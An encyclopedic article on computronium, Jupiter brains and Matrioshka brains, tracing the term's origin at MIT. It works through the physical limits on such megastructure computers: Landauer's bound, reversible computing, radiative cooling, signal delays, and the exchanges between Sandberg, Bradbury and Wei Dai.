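# Computronium, Jupiter Brains and Matrioshka Brains

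## Computronium and the heat cost of erasing information

Computronium is matter organised as a computer, usually in the best arrangement physics allows for a stated measure of performance. A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer built as a single body roughly the size of a planet. A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical set of computing shells nested around a star, each running on heat from the shell inside it.

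Nobody has built computronium, a Jupiter brain or a Matrioshka brain. The ideas come mostly from physicists, futurists and science-fiction writers of the 1990s, and people still use them to estimate what a very advanced civilisation or artificial intelligence could do with the matter and energy of a solar system. Those estimates depend heavily on heat, because a computer that erases information must give off a minimum amount of it, and an isolated object in space can lose heat permanently only by radiating it. This minimum applies to both Anders Sandberg's planet-sized designs and Robert Bradbury's shells, and one kilogram of matter is enough to illustrate it.

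### Where the word came from

The word "computronium" began as a nickname for a real machine. In the 1980s Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, of the Information Mechanics Group at MIT, were building special-purpose computers to run cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which every cell repeatedly updates its state by the same rule, using only the states of nearby cells. With a suitable rule, the grid behaves like a gas, a magnet or a travelling wave.

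*CAM-8* (Margolus, 1993) describes their most ambitious machine, the CAM-8. Each module holds a block of up to millions of cells in ordinary memory chips. It reads the cells in turn, looks up each new state in a table and writes it back, while a few wires carry bits to the six adjacent modules. All modules run the same program in lockstep, and users can enlarge the grid by adding modules. An eight-module prototype, with about as much hardware as a cheap workstation of the time, updated some 3 billion one-bit cells per second, matching the best supercomputers at this one kind of work.

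The earliest known printed use of the word is in Ivan Amato's article *Computronium* (Science News, 17 February 1990). According to the passage quoted in Wiktionary's *computronium* entry, Toffoli told Amato that he thought of CAM-8 as "computronium", a flexible element able to mimic all the others. The word blends "computer" with "neutronium", the imagined material of neutron stars. CAM-8 was not yet working then, because Toffoli's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) dates the first operational units to 1992.

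Many accounts date the word to 1991, the year of Amato's second article, "Speculating in Precious Computronium", in *Science*, and of Toffoli and Margolus's paper "Programmable matter" in *Physica D*. Chen (2021) credits the pair with coining "programmable matter" that year to describe CAM-8, although Toffoli's list of talks includes one with the same title in 1990. On this evidence the credit for "computronium" goes to Toffoli, though a word can circulate in a laboratory for years before a journalist hears it. Bradbury (2002) credited the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas in a mailing-list post, *Computronium*, and dated the word to May 1999, which is nine years too late.

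Toffoli thought of computronium as a single uniform medium that a programmer could make imitate a fluid one day and a crystal the next. Most people now use the word to mean the best possible computer for a given amount of matter.

Margolus connected the two by arguing that the best computer would be a uniform medium. In a 1992 book chapter, which Wiktionary quotes, he compared making ever smaller computers to refining an ore, and asked whether anyone could reach "100% pure 'Computronium'". His reasoning is in the CAM-8 paper. Signals take time to travel, so parts that frequently exchange data have to be close together. Matter already works through local interactions, and he concluded that the densest computer physics allows will have the same layout, with a great many small, identical parts, each connected to its neighbours.

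In *Crystalline Computation* (1998), Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. He wrote that a small chunk of such "computeronium" (his spelling) would outdo all the computers then in the world combined. The record of the CAM-8 machine supported this forecast only modestly, and he admitted that the machine had little impact. The fluid simulations it suited best turned out less useful than people had hoped, and most researchers stayed with supercomputers that were 1,000 times less cost-effective at the job but came with familiar software.

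By the end of 1998 the newer sense had taken over, at least among futurists. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Christophe Delriviere asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined his term for "optimized computational matters". Leitl (1998) replied by pasting in Margolus's forecast. Delriviere had asked about optimised matter in general, but the forecast was about a particular kind of lattice, and neither man remarked on the difference. After that the lattice dropped out of the definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky's glossary for *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defines computronium as matter turned into a "maximally efficient computer", with a cellular automaton of single atoms only as the typical example. Gildert's *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* describes a substance in which every atom does useful computing.

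### Best at what?

Bradbury objected in his 2002 post that "the best possible computer" doesn't specify a task. Hardware built for one kind of problem beats general-purpose hardware at that problem, so he thought computronium would always be specialised to some degree, and perhaps always under reconstruction as its owner's interests changed. But rebuilding takes time and energy, and the ideal design may need rare elements. Past some point, it is quicker to use the general-purpose machine already available.

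Even with the task left open, a designer has to choose what to optimise. Operations per second, operations per joule, memory per kilogram and latency (the time a signal needs to cross the computer) each lead to a different design. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd asked what one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could compute if limited only by the laws of physics. He called this hypothetical computer the "ultimate laptop".

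A computer's energy limits its speed. Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to the whole rest energy of a one-kilogram computer, mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates does not raise the total, because each gate then runs proportionately slower.

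Memory depends on entropy, which measures how many distinct states the matter can take. Lloyd calculated the maximum by treating the kilogram as pure radiation filling the litre. In that state it has a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin and can store 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. He says it resembles "a thermonuclear explosion", and he simply assumes that someone could control it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* later lowered the speed limit as well, by accounting for the imperfection of any real clock. Its bounds are a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing.

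Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, and a kilogram that has collapsed into a black hole. Knowing whether the black hole could compute would require a theory of quantum gravity, which does not yet exist.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Memory in bits | Flips per bit while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10⁵ |
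| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | about 10¹⁰ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 0.2 |

(The last figure for ordinary matter assumes a computer ten centimetres across, like the laptop.) In the ultimate laptop, each bit can flip some ten billion times before a signal from the first flip reaches the far side. The laptop therefore suits problems that split into many independent parts, but it is nearly useless for a calculation in which each step needs a result from the other side of the machine. A signal can travel around the black hole faster than a bit can flip, but the black hole has less than a hundred-trillionth of the laptop's memory and would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. None of the three is computronium for every purpose. A designer who cares most about operations per joule would reject both the laptop and the black hole and look for something cold and slow.

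### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The reason for preferring cold machines goes back to the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961. At the microscopic level the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Given the complete present state of a closed system, one could in principle work out its past. Erasure looks like an exception. A memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0, and nothing in the cell shows which it was. The difference has to survive somewhere, and if it does not survive in another part of the memory, it survives in the motion of molecules that nobody is tracking. Physicists count that as an increase in entropy of at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. To pass that much entropy to surroundings at absolute temperature T, the computer must release heat of at least

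kT ln 2 for each bit erased.

This is Landauer's bound. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second. The bound is proportional to temperature. Compared with 300 K, one watt can power a hundred times as many erasures at 3 K, and about two million times fewer at the temperature of Lloyd's laptop.

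The bound applies only to erasing information. Lloyd recounts that John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, and that this turned out to be false. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so its input can be recovered from its output. It loses no information and has no minimum heat output. An AND gate loses information because it turns two bits into one, and three different inputs all produce 0. A computer's erasure rate, in bits per second, can therefore be far lower than its rate of operations. Estimates for very large computers often treat the two as the same.

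Existing chips operate far above the bound. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, cites a 2017 source for a switching energy of about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per event. He describes this as about 10,000 times the bound, but the ratio is closer to 3,500. Switching energies have probably fallen since 2017, but hardly by a factor of thousands. The figure also excludes the energy a chip uses to move data along its wires, so the gap is wider for a complete calculation.

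Takahashi estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts. A computer that matched this rate at 300 K and erased ten bits per calculation at Landauer's bound would need 0.3 milliwatts. Conventional computing can still improve a great deal before the bound limits it.

### Reversible computing

Computers can go past that point by not erasing information. Reversible computing uses steps that can be undone, so no step loses information and Landauer's bound does not apply. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps. In *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985), Bennett and Landauer wrote that there seems to be no minimum amount of energy needed for each logical step.

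The standard building block is a logic gate that Toffoli introduced in 1981. It takes three bits, X, Y and Z, and flips Z only if both X and Y are 1. If Z starts at 0, the gate computes "X AND Y" and stores the result in Z. Because X and Y are unchanged, a second pass through the same gate restores all three bits to their original values.

An ordinary AND gate has one output, but the reversible version has three, two of which the next step may not need. If the machine erases these leftovers, it releases the heat that the reversible design was meant to avoid. Bennett's solution was to run the program forwards and keep every leftover, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards until the leftovers have turned back into the original input. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the memory needed for leftovers grows with the length of the calculation. Bennett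 later found schedules that use much less memory but repeat more of the steps.

Real circuits must run more slowly to give off less heat. In the usual designs, which move electric charge gradually from one part of the circuit to another, the heat per operation falls roughly in proportion to the circuit's speed and reaches zero only if the circuit takes forever. Engineers have built reversible circuits, and Lloyd reports that they give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

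This matters more in larger computers. A solid block of processors produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so each processor's share of the surface shrinks as the block grows. Margolus gave this as a reason to build his crystals from reversible elements. *Ultimate Theoretical Models* likewise argues that a three-dimensional mesh of reversible processors is the best realistic model for a computer meant to grow without limit. Such a mesh is close to computronium in Toffoli's original sense. Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, is more guarded, writing that reversible machines may help in certain ways but are still subject to basic limits.

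Error correction is the hardest of those limits to avoid. Stray heat, radiation and faulty parts flip bits at random. A computer can store its data with enough redundancy to find a flipped bit and flip it back, but it then holds a record of which bit went wrong. Running the program backwards will not remove that record, because it came from noise rather than from the program. These records accumulate until the machine erases them, and Landauer's bound applies to every one. Lloyd puts the minimum heat released by correcting ε errors per second at ε × kT ln 2 joules per second, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. A reversible computer can make its erasure rate very small compared with its speed, but cannot bring it to zero as long as its parts sometimes fail.

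### Radiating the heat away

Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at temperature T can emit at most σT⁴ watts per square metre as thermal radiation, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. This limit is 459 watts per square metre at 300 K, and doubling the temperature multiplies it by sixteen.

The law, applied to the six faces of Lloyd's one-litre laptop at 5.87 × 10⁸ K, gives his figure of 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts for the heat it radiates, slightly more than the Sun's output. Even at that rate, the laptop could remove its errors only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. It would also have to take in and radiate the energy equivalent of its entire mass several times per nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run below the maximum speed.

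The kilogram of ordinary matter is a less extreme case, but it faces the same obstacle. If it performs its 10⁴⁰ operations per second at 300 K and erases one bit in each, it releases 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts. Radiating that much heat at 300 K requires a surface about 120 times the area of the Earth. With a radiator of one square metre, it could erase only one bit for every 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A hotter radiator lets a computer erase bits at the same rate with less radiator area, but each erasure takes more energy. The power radiated per square metre rises as T⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, while the minimum energy needed to erase a bit rises as T. The maximum number of bits erased per second per square metre of radiator therefore rises as T³. This limit is 1.6 × 10²³ at 300 K and eight times higher at 600 K, where erasing each bit takes twice as much energy.

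## The Jupiter brain: how heat and distance limit a planet-sized computer

A planet has some 10²⁵ times the mass of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, but far less surface per kilogram to radiate heat from. The first people to propose turning planets into computers were thinking mainly about mass. In *Meme trace*, Sandberg (1999) credited the idea to Keith Henson, an American space-settlement campaigner who wanted to convert Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. Sandberg guessed that the British novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first author to imagine a planet-sized mind. The name "Jupiter brain" caught on in the early 1990s on the Extropians mailing list. Sandberg later acknowledged that the name is slightly misleading, since the object need not be close to Jupiter's size or resemble a brain.

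Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, did the most to work out the physics of the idea. In *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), he examined what physics allows any very large computer to do. A draft of this survey existed by 1997, and Hanson (1999) announced the finished paper in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* in December 1999.

### Density, speed, size and communication

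The lecture notes *Matrioshka Brains* list the paper's main figures. Diamondoid, a diamond-like material built atom by atom, could store about 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The crushed matter of a white dwarf might store 10³⁰ bits in the same volume, and neutron star matter 10⁴⁰, if anyone could make a computer out of either. Molecular devices cannot switch faster than about once every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, because faster switching takes enough energy to break chemical bonds.

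Gravity limits the size of a solid Jupiter brain. In a diamondoid body larger than about 10,000 km, the pressure at the centre exceeds the energy per unit volume that holds the atoms together. Jupiter's radius is about 70,000 km, so a solid diamondoid Jupiter brain could not be as big as Jupiter.

Quantum mechanics limits a light signal of P watts to about 2 × 10¹⁷ × √P bits per second. Because of the square root, a hundred channels sharing one watt can carry ten times as much as a single channel using the whole watt. A designer short of power would therefore use many weak channels side by side, which take up space.

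### Zeus, a planet made mostly of wiring

Sandberg combined these limits in a design he named Zeus. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives its diameter as 18,000 km and its mass as 1.8 times the Earth's. Zeus is also described as "a 9,000 km sphere", and its mass shows that this figure must be the radius. A radius of 9,000 km gives a density of about 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, the same as diamond, while a diameter of 9,000 km would make Zeus eight times denser, and denser than any metal.

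The processors are reversible circuits made of quantum dots, specks of semiconductor small enough to confine single electrons. They sit alongside molecular memory in a layer about 1.35 km thick at the surface. Optical links fill nearly all the space beneath that layer, more than 99.9% of the volume. A shell around the sphere blocks radiation and carries the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shell supply the power. Sandberg suggested collecting the carbon from the cores of gas giants, or from a star.

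Wiring takes up almost the whole planet for a geometric reason, even though Sandberg assumed a sparse network in which only 1% of links run long distances. If the long links run straight between random points on the surface of a sphere of radius R, their average length is 4R/3. N links with cross-sectional area a then fill a volume of 4NaR/3. The sphere's volume is 4πR³/3, so N cannot exceed πR²/a.

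Doubling Zeus's radius gives it eight times the volume but room for only four times as many long links. If the number of long links per processor stays fixed, the number of processors also grows only fourfold. The surface area grows fourfold too, so the computing layer stays the same thickness. Making it thicker would require thinner links or fewer links per processor.

Sandberg thought that putting the processors on the outside and running the connections through the middle made the best use of volume and was the easiest to cool. The human brain has a similar layout, with a folded sheet of cells over a mass of connecting fibres.

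Links that took up no space, such as laser beams through a vacuum, would remove the volume problem but would still have to span the distances. Vitanyi (1987) proved a lower bound on the average length of the links in any network, given its symmetry and the number of steps needed to cross it. The proof holds even for links with no volume, and it shows that many layouts used in parallel computers of the time scale badly in three dimensions.

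### Heat from the volume has to leave through the surface

Some early estimates of a Jupiter brain's power ignored heat. *Jupiter brain substrate*, a May 1999 post to the Extropians list, multiplied the expected speed of a cubic centimetre of nanocomputers by a tenth of the volume of a sphere 100,000 km across, to get about 10⁴³ million instructions per second. By Landauer's bound, such a sphere at 300 K could radiate the heat of only about 5 × 10³⁹ bit erasures per second. The machine could reach the estimated speed only if it erased no more than about one bit per billion instructions.

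In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg worked out how large a computer can grow before it overheats. Suppose that each cubic metre gives off P watts. A sphere of radius R produces 4πR³P/3 watts in total. If it cools only by thermal radiation from its surface, at temperature T, it can lose at most 4πR² × σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Setting the two equal gives the largest possible radius:

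R = 3σT⁴/P.

Sandberg took 3,600 K as the highest temperature that molecular matter can survive without melting. The table adds the corresponding radii at 300 K.

| Type of computer | Watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a present-day chip | 100,000,000 | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Quantum dots at full speed | 61,787 | 460 m | 2.2 cm |
| Like a human brain | 14,300 | 2 km | 10 cm |
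| Quantum dots at 3% of full speed | 62 | 460 km | 22 m |

(Sandberg rounds 460 to 470.) The 3,600 K column is very optimistic. Brain tissue and present-day chips fail at a small fraction of that temperature, and Sandberg assumes that heat spreads efficiently through the interior. In a real sphere, the centre must be hotter than the surface for heat to flow outwards, so a sphere with its surface at 3,600 K would be melting inside. Even with these optimistic assumptions, a sphere of 6,000 km radius could dissipate less than 5 watts per cubic metre. At 300 K, the limit would be about a fifth of a milliwatt per cubic metre.

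The radius grows steeply with temperature, which favours running hot. If each cubic metre performs C computations per second, the whole sphere performs 36πσ³T¹²C/P³. (The post has 108π, which is three times too large.) With P fixed, doubling the temperature would multiply the total by 4,096. At Landauer's bound, however, each erasure takes more energy in a hotter machine, so P rises with temperature. For a fixed number of erasures per cubic metre, the total grows as T⁹, which is still a very strong reason to run hot for anyone with energy to spare.

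A designer who has already settled on the size of the sphere gains less from heat. Multiplying the limit on erasures per square metre of radiator by the sphere's surface area gives a maximum erasure rate of

4πR²σT³/(k ln 2).

For a radius of 6,000 km at 300 K, this comes to about 7 × 10³⁷ erasures per second, and the sphere gives off 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, slightly more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 3,600 K it could erase 1,728 times as many bits per second, using twelve times as much energy for each. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) showed that the limit may be up to a third higher, because thermal radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy as this calculation assumes.

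The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. At 300 K, a sphere of 6,000 km radius could sustain that rate only if it erased no more than one bit per 14,000 operations.

Sandberg's erasure figures for a planet-sized system are too high. He allows 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre and gets a maximum of 6.7 × 10¹⁹ to 6.7 × 10²⁰ erasures per second in each cubic metre at 3,600 K, and about a thousand times more at 3 K. These figures follow only if ln 2 (0.693) is replaced by the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301). With ln 2, the maximum is 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.9 × 10²⁰ at 3,600 K, and 3.5 × 10²² to 3.5 × 10²³ at 3 K.

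The second problem matters more. A planet must be near 3,600 K to radiate a few watts per cubic metre of its volume from its own surface. To shed even one watt per cubic metre at 3 K, a body of 6,000 km radius would need a radiator with the area of a sphere centred on the Sun and reaching most of the way to Neptune's orbit. The faint background radiation of space would make the required area larger still. If both planets use only their own surfaces, the hot one can erase about 1.7 billion times as many bits per second as the cold one.

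### Slower processors, larger computers

Reversible processors allow a larger sphere because they give off less heat per operation when they run more slowly. This heat falls roughly in proportion to speed, and so does the number of operations per second, so the power density falls as the square of the speed. Sandberg's example is quantum-dot logic slowed to about 3% of full speed. It gives off a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so the sphere can have a thousand times the radius and a billion times the volume. Although each cubic metre does about 32 times less work, the whole sphere does some 30 million times more.

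A sphere of 6,000 km radius would have to run its processors about 114 times slower than full speed if its surface were at 3,600 K, or about 16,000 times slower at 300 K. If the processors run as fast as the heat limit allows, their speed falls with radius R as 1/√R while the sphere's volume grows as R³, so the total number of operations per second still grows, as R^(5/2).

Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, derived the same scaling on much more general grounds. In any convex region with surface area A and volume V, the sustained rate of computing grows no faster than √(AV), for both quantum and classical machines. For machines that erase a bit at every step, the rate grows no faster than A. The advantage of reversible computing therefore grows only as the square root of the radius, so making a sphere a million times wider increases the advantage a thousandfold. In *On the performance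 and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), Earley adds that a reversible computer could use its full volume only at absolute zero. Earley also found that the limits become stricter in objects large enough for general relativity to matter.

Error correction requires erasing bits, and slowing down does not raise the limit on how many the computer can erase per second. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) points out that a given supply of usable energy allows the same number of erasures whether the machine is reversible or not. The 300 K planet can still erase only 7 × 10³⁷ bits per second. If its parts fail too often to correct the errors within that limit, it has to slow down further.

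### Pumping the heat out

The sphere could also carry its heat to the surface in a coolant and spread it over radiators much larger than itself. The difficulty is that the pipes displace processors. Sandberg supposed that one square metre of pipe, seen end-on, can carry X watts. If V is the volume of computronium within radius R, it produces PV watts, and the pipes that pass outwards at that radius take up an area of PV/X. The rest of the area is free for processors, so V grows with R at the rate

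dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

Near the centre there is little heat to remove, so processors can fill almost all the space. Farther out, the pipes must also carry the heat from everything closer to the centre, which leaves less room for processors. In a large sphere of radius R, the computing volume grows only as R², and the fraction of the sphere that computes falls towards 3X/(PR).

Sandberg set X at 100,000 watts per square metre, the top of the range for ordinary pumped coolants with a temperature difference of about one degree. By his equation, a sphere of 1 km radius with quantum dots running at full speed would contain about 20 million cubic metres of computronium, or 0.5% of its volume. The post gives 7.7 million cubic metres and a fraction of "about 0.001", but neither figure follows from the equation. Superfluid helium, which he considered for very cold machines, carries about a tenth as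 much heat and would cut the computronium's share of the volume from 0.5% to roughly 0.06%.

His figure for the slowed version is correct. At 3% of full speed, computronium fills 86% of the same sphere. The slowed machine does five to six times as much computing as the full-speed one and gives off less than a fifth of the heat. But the fraction of the sphere that computronium fills depends on P times R, so at a radius of 1,000 km it is back to 0.5%, even for the slowed machine.

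Once the heat reaches the surface, the computer still has to radiate it into space. The fast 1 km sphere produces 1.25 trillion watts. To radiate that at 300 K, it needs a flat panel about 37 km on each side, with both faces exposed to cold space. Sandberg suggested reflectors to keep sunlight off the radiators.

Cooling the processors below the temperature of the radiators saves no energy. *Slysh haloes* (2026) gives Q(T₀ − T)/T as the minimum work needed to pump heat Q from hardware at temperature T to surroundings at a higher temperature T₀. Adding the original heat gives a total of QT₀/T. If Q is the minimum heat for one erasure, kT ln 2, the total is kT₀ ln 2, the same as for an erasure at the higher temperature. The minimum energy therefore depends on how cold the radiators are, and cold radiators have to be enormous.

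### Forty milliseconds from side to side

Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a body with a radius of 6,000 km, and about half that to travel between two points picked at random inside it. If every part had to receive a signal from every other part before taking its next step, the computer could take at most 25 steps per second.

In the 1999 paper, Sandberg measured how well a computer can work as a single unit by dividing its size by the distance a signal travels during one operation. A human brain is about 10 cm across, its cells take about a millisecond to act, and its signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, so the ratio is about 1. The ratio is about 0.3 for an ordinary microprocessor and 60 million for Zeus with nanosecond processors.

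Large computers can work if they are organised as a hierarchy. Small units stay synchronised internally and exchange results with their neighbours less often, larger groups communicate less often still, and operations across the whole planet run only as fast as its longest links allow. With nanosecond steps, a synchronised unit can have a radius of at most 15 cm, or half that if its parts must also get a reply within one step. The computing layer of Zeus has room for about 10²⁰ units of 15 cm radius. Slowing the processors allows larger units, but the heat limit then allows the whole sphere to grow by a larger factor. At 3% of the original speed, the units are 32 times wider and the sphere is 1,000 times wider, so it contains about 30,000 times as many units.

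Like Lloyd's laptop, a hierarchy suits work that splits into mostly independent pieces, such as searching a vast number of possibilities or running many separate simulations, but it does not produce a single fast mind. Sandberg accepted this and imagined a civilisation whose individual members think so fast that the universe seems frozen to them, while the civilisation as a whole is slow enough that the universe seems to move at a convenient speed.

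Henson, who had wanted to convert Jupiter, came to think that the delays ruled out even Moon-sized brains. In a 2012 essay, reproduced in Jason Resch's post *Upload/Download* (2024), he argued that people running as software would compete to think faster, perhaps a million times faster than biological humans. At that speed, someone on one side of a planet with a radius of 6,000 km would wait what felt like 22 hours for a reply from the other. Henson thought people in a conversation would tolerate a wait of at most two subjective seconds, which limits a community to a sphere 300 metres across. He calculated that 28 million minds could live on the sphere's surface and proposed sinking it in the deep ocean for cooling. His conclusion depends on the competition for speed, though. People who cared more about having a large population or long lives than about thinking quickly would have no reason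 to stay so close together.

### Bradbury's case against Jupiter brains

Robert Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called the planet-sized design "an obsolete concept" and proposed his nested shells instead. He argued that a body the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy on friction as it pumped coolant through its interior.

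The first is easy to confirm. To radiate the Sun's entire output, Jupiter's surface would have to be at about 18,000 K, three times as hot as the Sun's. At Sandberg's limit of 3,600 K, it could radiate about 0.15% of that output. A Jupiter brain therefore can't get the most computing from a star. This isn't a problem for Zeus, which runs on its own fusion reactors and wasn't designed to use a star's whole output.

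Sandberg's cooling model can't be used to answer the second objection, because it leaves out the energy spent on pumping. Slower processors would help, since producing a thousandth of the heat would require only a thousandth of the coolant flow, but nobody has calculated the friction for a design like Zeus. Bradbury gave no figures either, so his "most" is a guess.

He also considered filling a solar system with many small Jupiter brains, but rejected the idea because each would warm its neighbours, so they would need more and more shielding and refrigeration. He conceded that a Jupiter brain might give the quickest answer to a limited set of problems, and that the design "works great if you only have a few of them". Such problems would be too large for a small computer and too tightly connected to spread around a star.

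In a later post, Sandberg concluded that asteroid-sized machines would be far easier to build, and that anything as large as a planet would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of passive storage, since "Processors by their nature tend to be hot and small." In a magazine article reposted by StatNano (2024), he also abandoned the idea of a single solid body, which he said would collapse under its own weight, and recommended spreading a planet's mass into a swarm of separate nodes that could collect sunlight.

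## The Matrioshka brain: nested computing shells around a star

Robert Bradbury, an American programmer and biotechnology entrepreneur, wanted a computer that could use a star's whole energy output, which no planet-sized body can radiate without melting. In July 1999 he named his design the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. His fullest account is a manuscript he worked on from 1997 to 2000 and labelled as not peer reviewed. He told a reader in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), a post to the Extropians list, that the manuscript was more "a collection of notes" than a formal paper.

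Bradbury started from the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most or all of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed it in 1960. A rigid shell would be unstable, so each layer of a Matrioshka brain would be a swarm of separate units in orbit. Each unit has a collector facing the star, computers behind the collector, coolant, and a radiator facing outwards. The innermost layer runs on starlight, and each layer further out runs on the heat radiated by the layer inside it.

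Each layer radiates as many watts as it receives, but at a lower temperature, so the next layer can get less work out of each watt. Bradbury thought that a single layer might use about 30% of a star's energy and a nested set 80–90%. He estimated that the whole structure would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thought capacity of the human population.

### From the hot layers to the cold ones

A shell that captures all the Sun's light and radiates it only outwards has a temperature of 394 K at the Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (au). A shell at half that temperature needs sixteen times the area, so it must be four times as far out. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 au would have roughly the mass of the Earth. Scaling up from his estimate gives the masses in the table.

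| Shell temperature | Distance from the Sun | Mass at 1 cm thick, in Earths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 au | 0.02 |
| 300 K | 1.7 au | 3 |
| 100 K | 15.5 au | 240 |
| 30 K | 172 au | 30,000 |
| 10 K | 1,550 au | 2.4 million |

Bradbury doubted that the planets hold enough mass for the coldest layer, and these figures support his doubt. All the planets together have the mass of about 450 Earths, most of it hydrogen and helium. They would make a film about two thousandths of a millimetre thick if spread over the 10 K shell. Bradbury wanted the coldest layer to radiate at or slightly above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7 K radiation that fills space. A radiator at exactly that temperature loses no heat overall, and a shell at 3 K would have to be nearly half a light-year from the Sun.

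He chose each layer's material by the temperature it had to survive. His list runs from titanium carbide, aluminium oxide and diamond through silicon carbide, gallium arsenide and silicon to organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors. Using many materials also takes better advantage of a solar system's mix of elements, although he suspected that there would be too little material for some layers, such as the gallium arsenide one. Each layer would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to keep signal delays short. The superconductors would have to be colder than liquid nitrogen, so he placed their radiators beyond the outer planets. This is about right, since a shell at Neptune's distance would be at 72 K.

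He expected the computers in every unit to weigh very little compared with the radiators and coolant. He admitted that this part of the design still needed work.

Bradbury thought that a civilisation able to use a planet's energy would very quickly go on to use its star's. Its Matrioshka brain would then get colder with age, as it added outer layers for long-term storage. The energy needed to pull planets apart against their own gravity is consistent with this sequence. With the Sun's entire output and no losses, dismantling Mercury would take a little over an hour and the Earth about a week, but Saturn would take 18 years and Jupiter at least 170. The hot inner layers could therefore be built from small planets almost at once, while the cold outer ones, which need far more mass, would have to wait until the giant planets were dismantled. These are minimum times, because a real builder would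 have to make the collectors first and would waste much of the energy.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, called the whole layout "highly inefficient" because each computing element heats the others (Dai 1999, in a reply also headed *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*). He also objected that it collects energy, computes and erases bits all in the same place. Dai wanted a reversible computing core that never erases anything and sends its unwanted bits to sites at the edge of the civilisation, or around black holes. The core could be one very cold sphere.

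Dai had already suggested in 1997 that black holes could be used as refrigerators, since erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold. The economist Robin Hanson (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, answered that erasing a bit produces the same entropy at any temperature. He argued that if cold erasure saved energy, one could build a perpetual-motion machine by erasing bits in a cold place and running the process backwards in a hot one. But that cycle would be an ordinary heat engine, since it has somewhere cold to dump heat. Hanson's later version of the argument is sound. Anyone with access to a cold place can instead erase bits in a hot one and get the extra energy from a heat engine running between the two. Dai (1998) accepted this, but guessed that moving information might be more convenient than moving energy.

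Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, argued that the layers do not pollute one another, because each radiates only outwards and its waste heat powers the next layer. Only a cluster of Matrioshka brains around several stars would have the problem that Dai described. Bradbury called erasure at black holes very interesting, but much easier in theory than in practice. He rejected the cold core because refrigeration below 2.7 K would take a great deal of energy, and even at 50 to 100 K the radiators would be so large that they slowed communication. He also repeated his objection that Jupiter brains lose power to pumping coolant.

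Bradbury was right about the shells, but his point about pumping is weaker. He said, without showing the calculation, that pumping would take more than 99.999% of the power in a planet-sized computer. That assumes a core that gives off a lot of heat, and Dai's would give off very little. However, parts of Dai's core would sometimes fail, and every record left by error correction would have to travel to the edge as a signal. Neither Bradbury nor Dai calculated how much energy and wiring this would take.

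### Two shells erase no more bits than one

Dai's suggestion that computing and erasing need not happen together raises the question of what the inner shells are for. Wright answered it by counting entropy in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. He assumed the best case for every shell, including that optical circulators (devices that send light along different paths depending on its direction) stop the shells from radiating back towards the star. Bradbury's outward-only radiation is therefore possible in principle.

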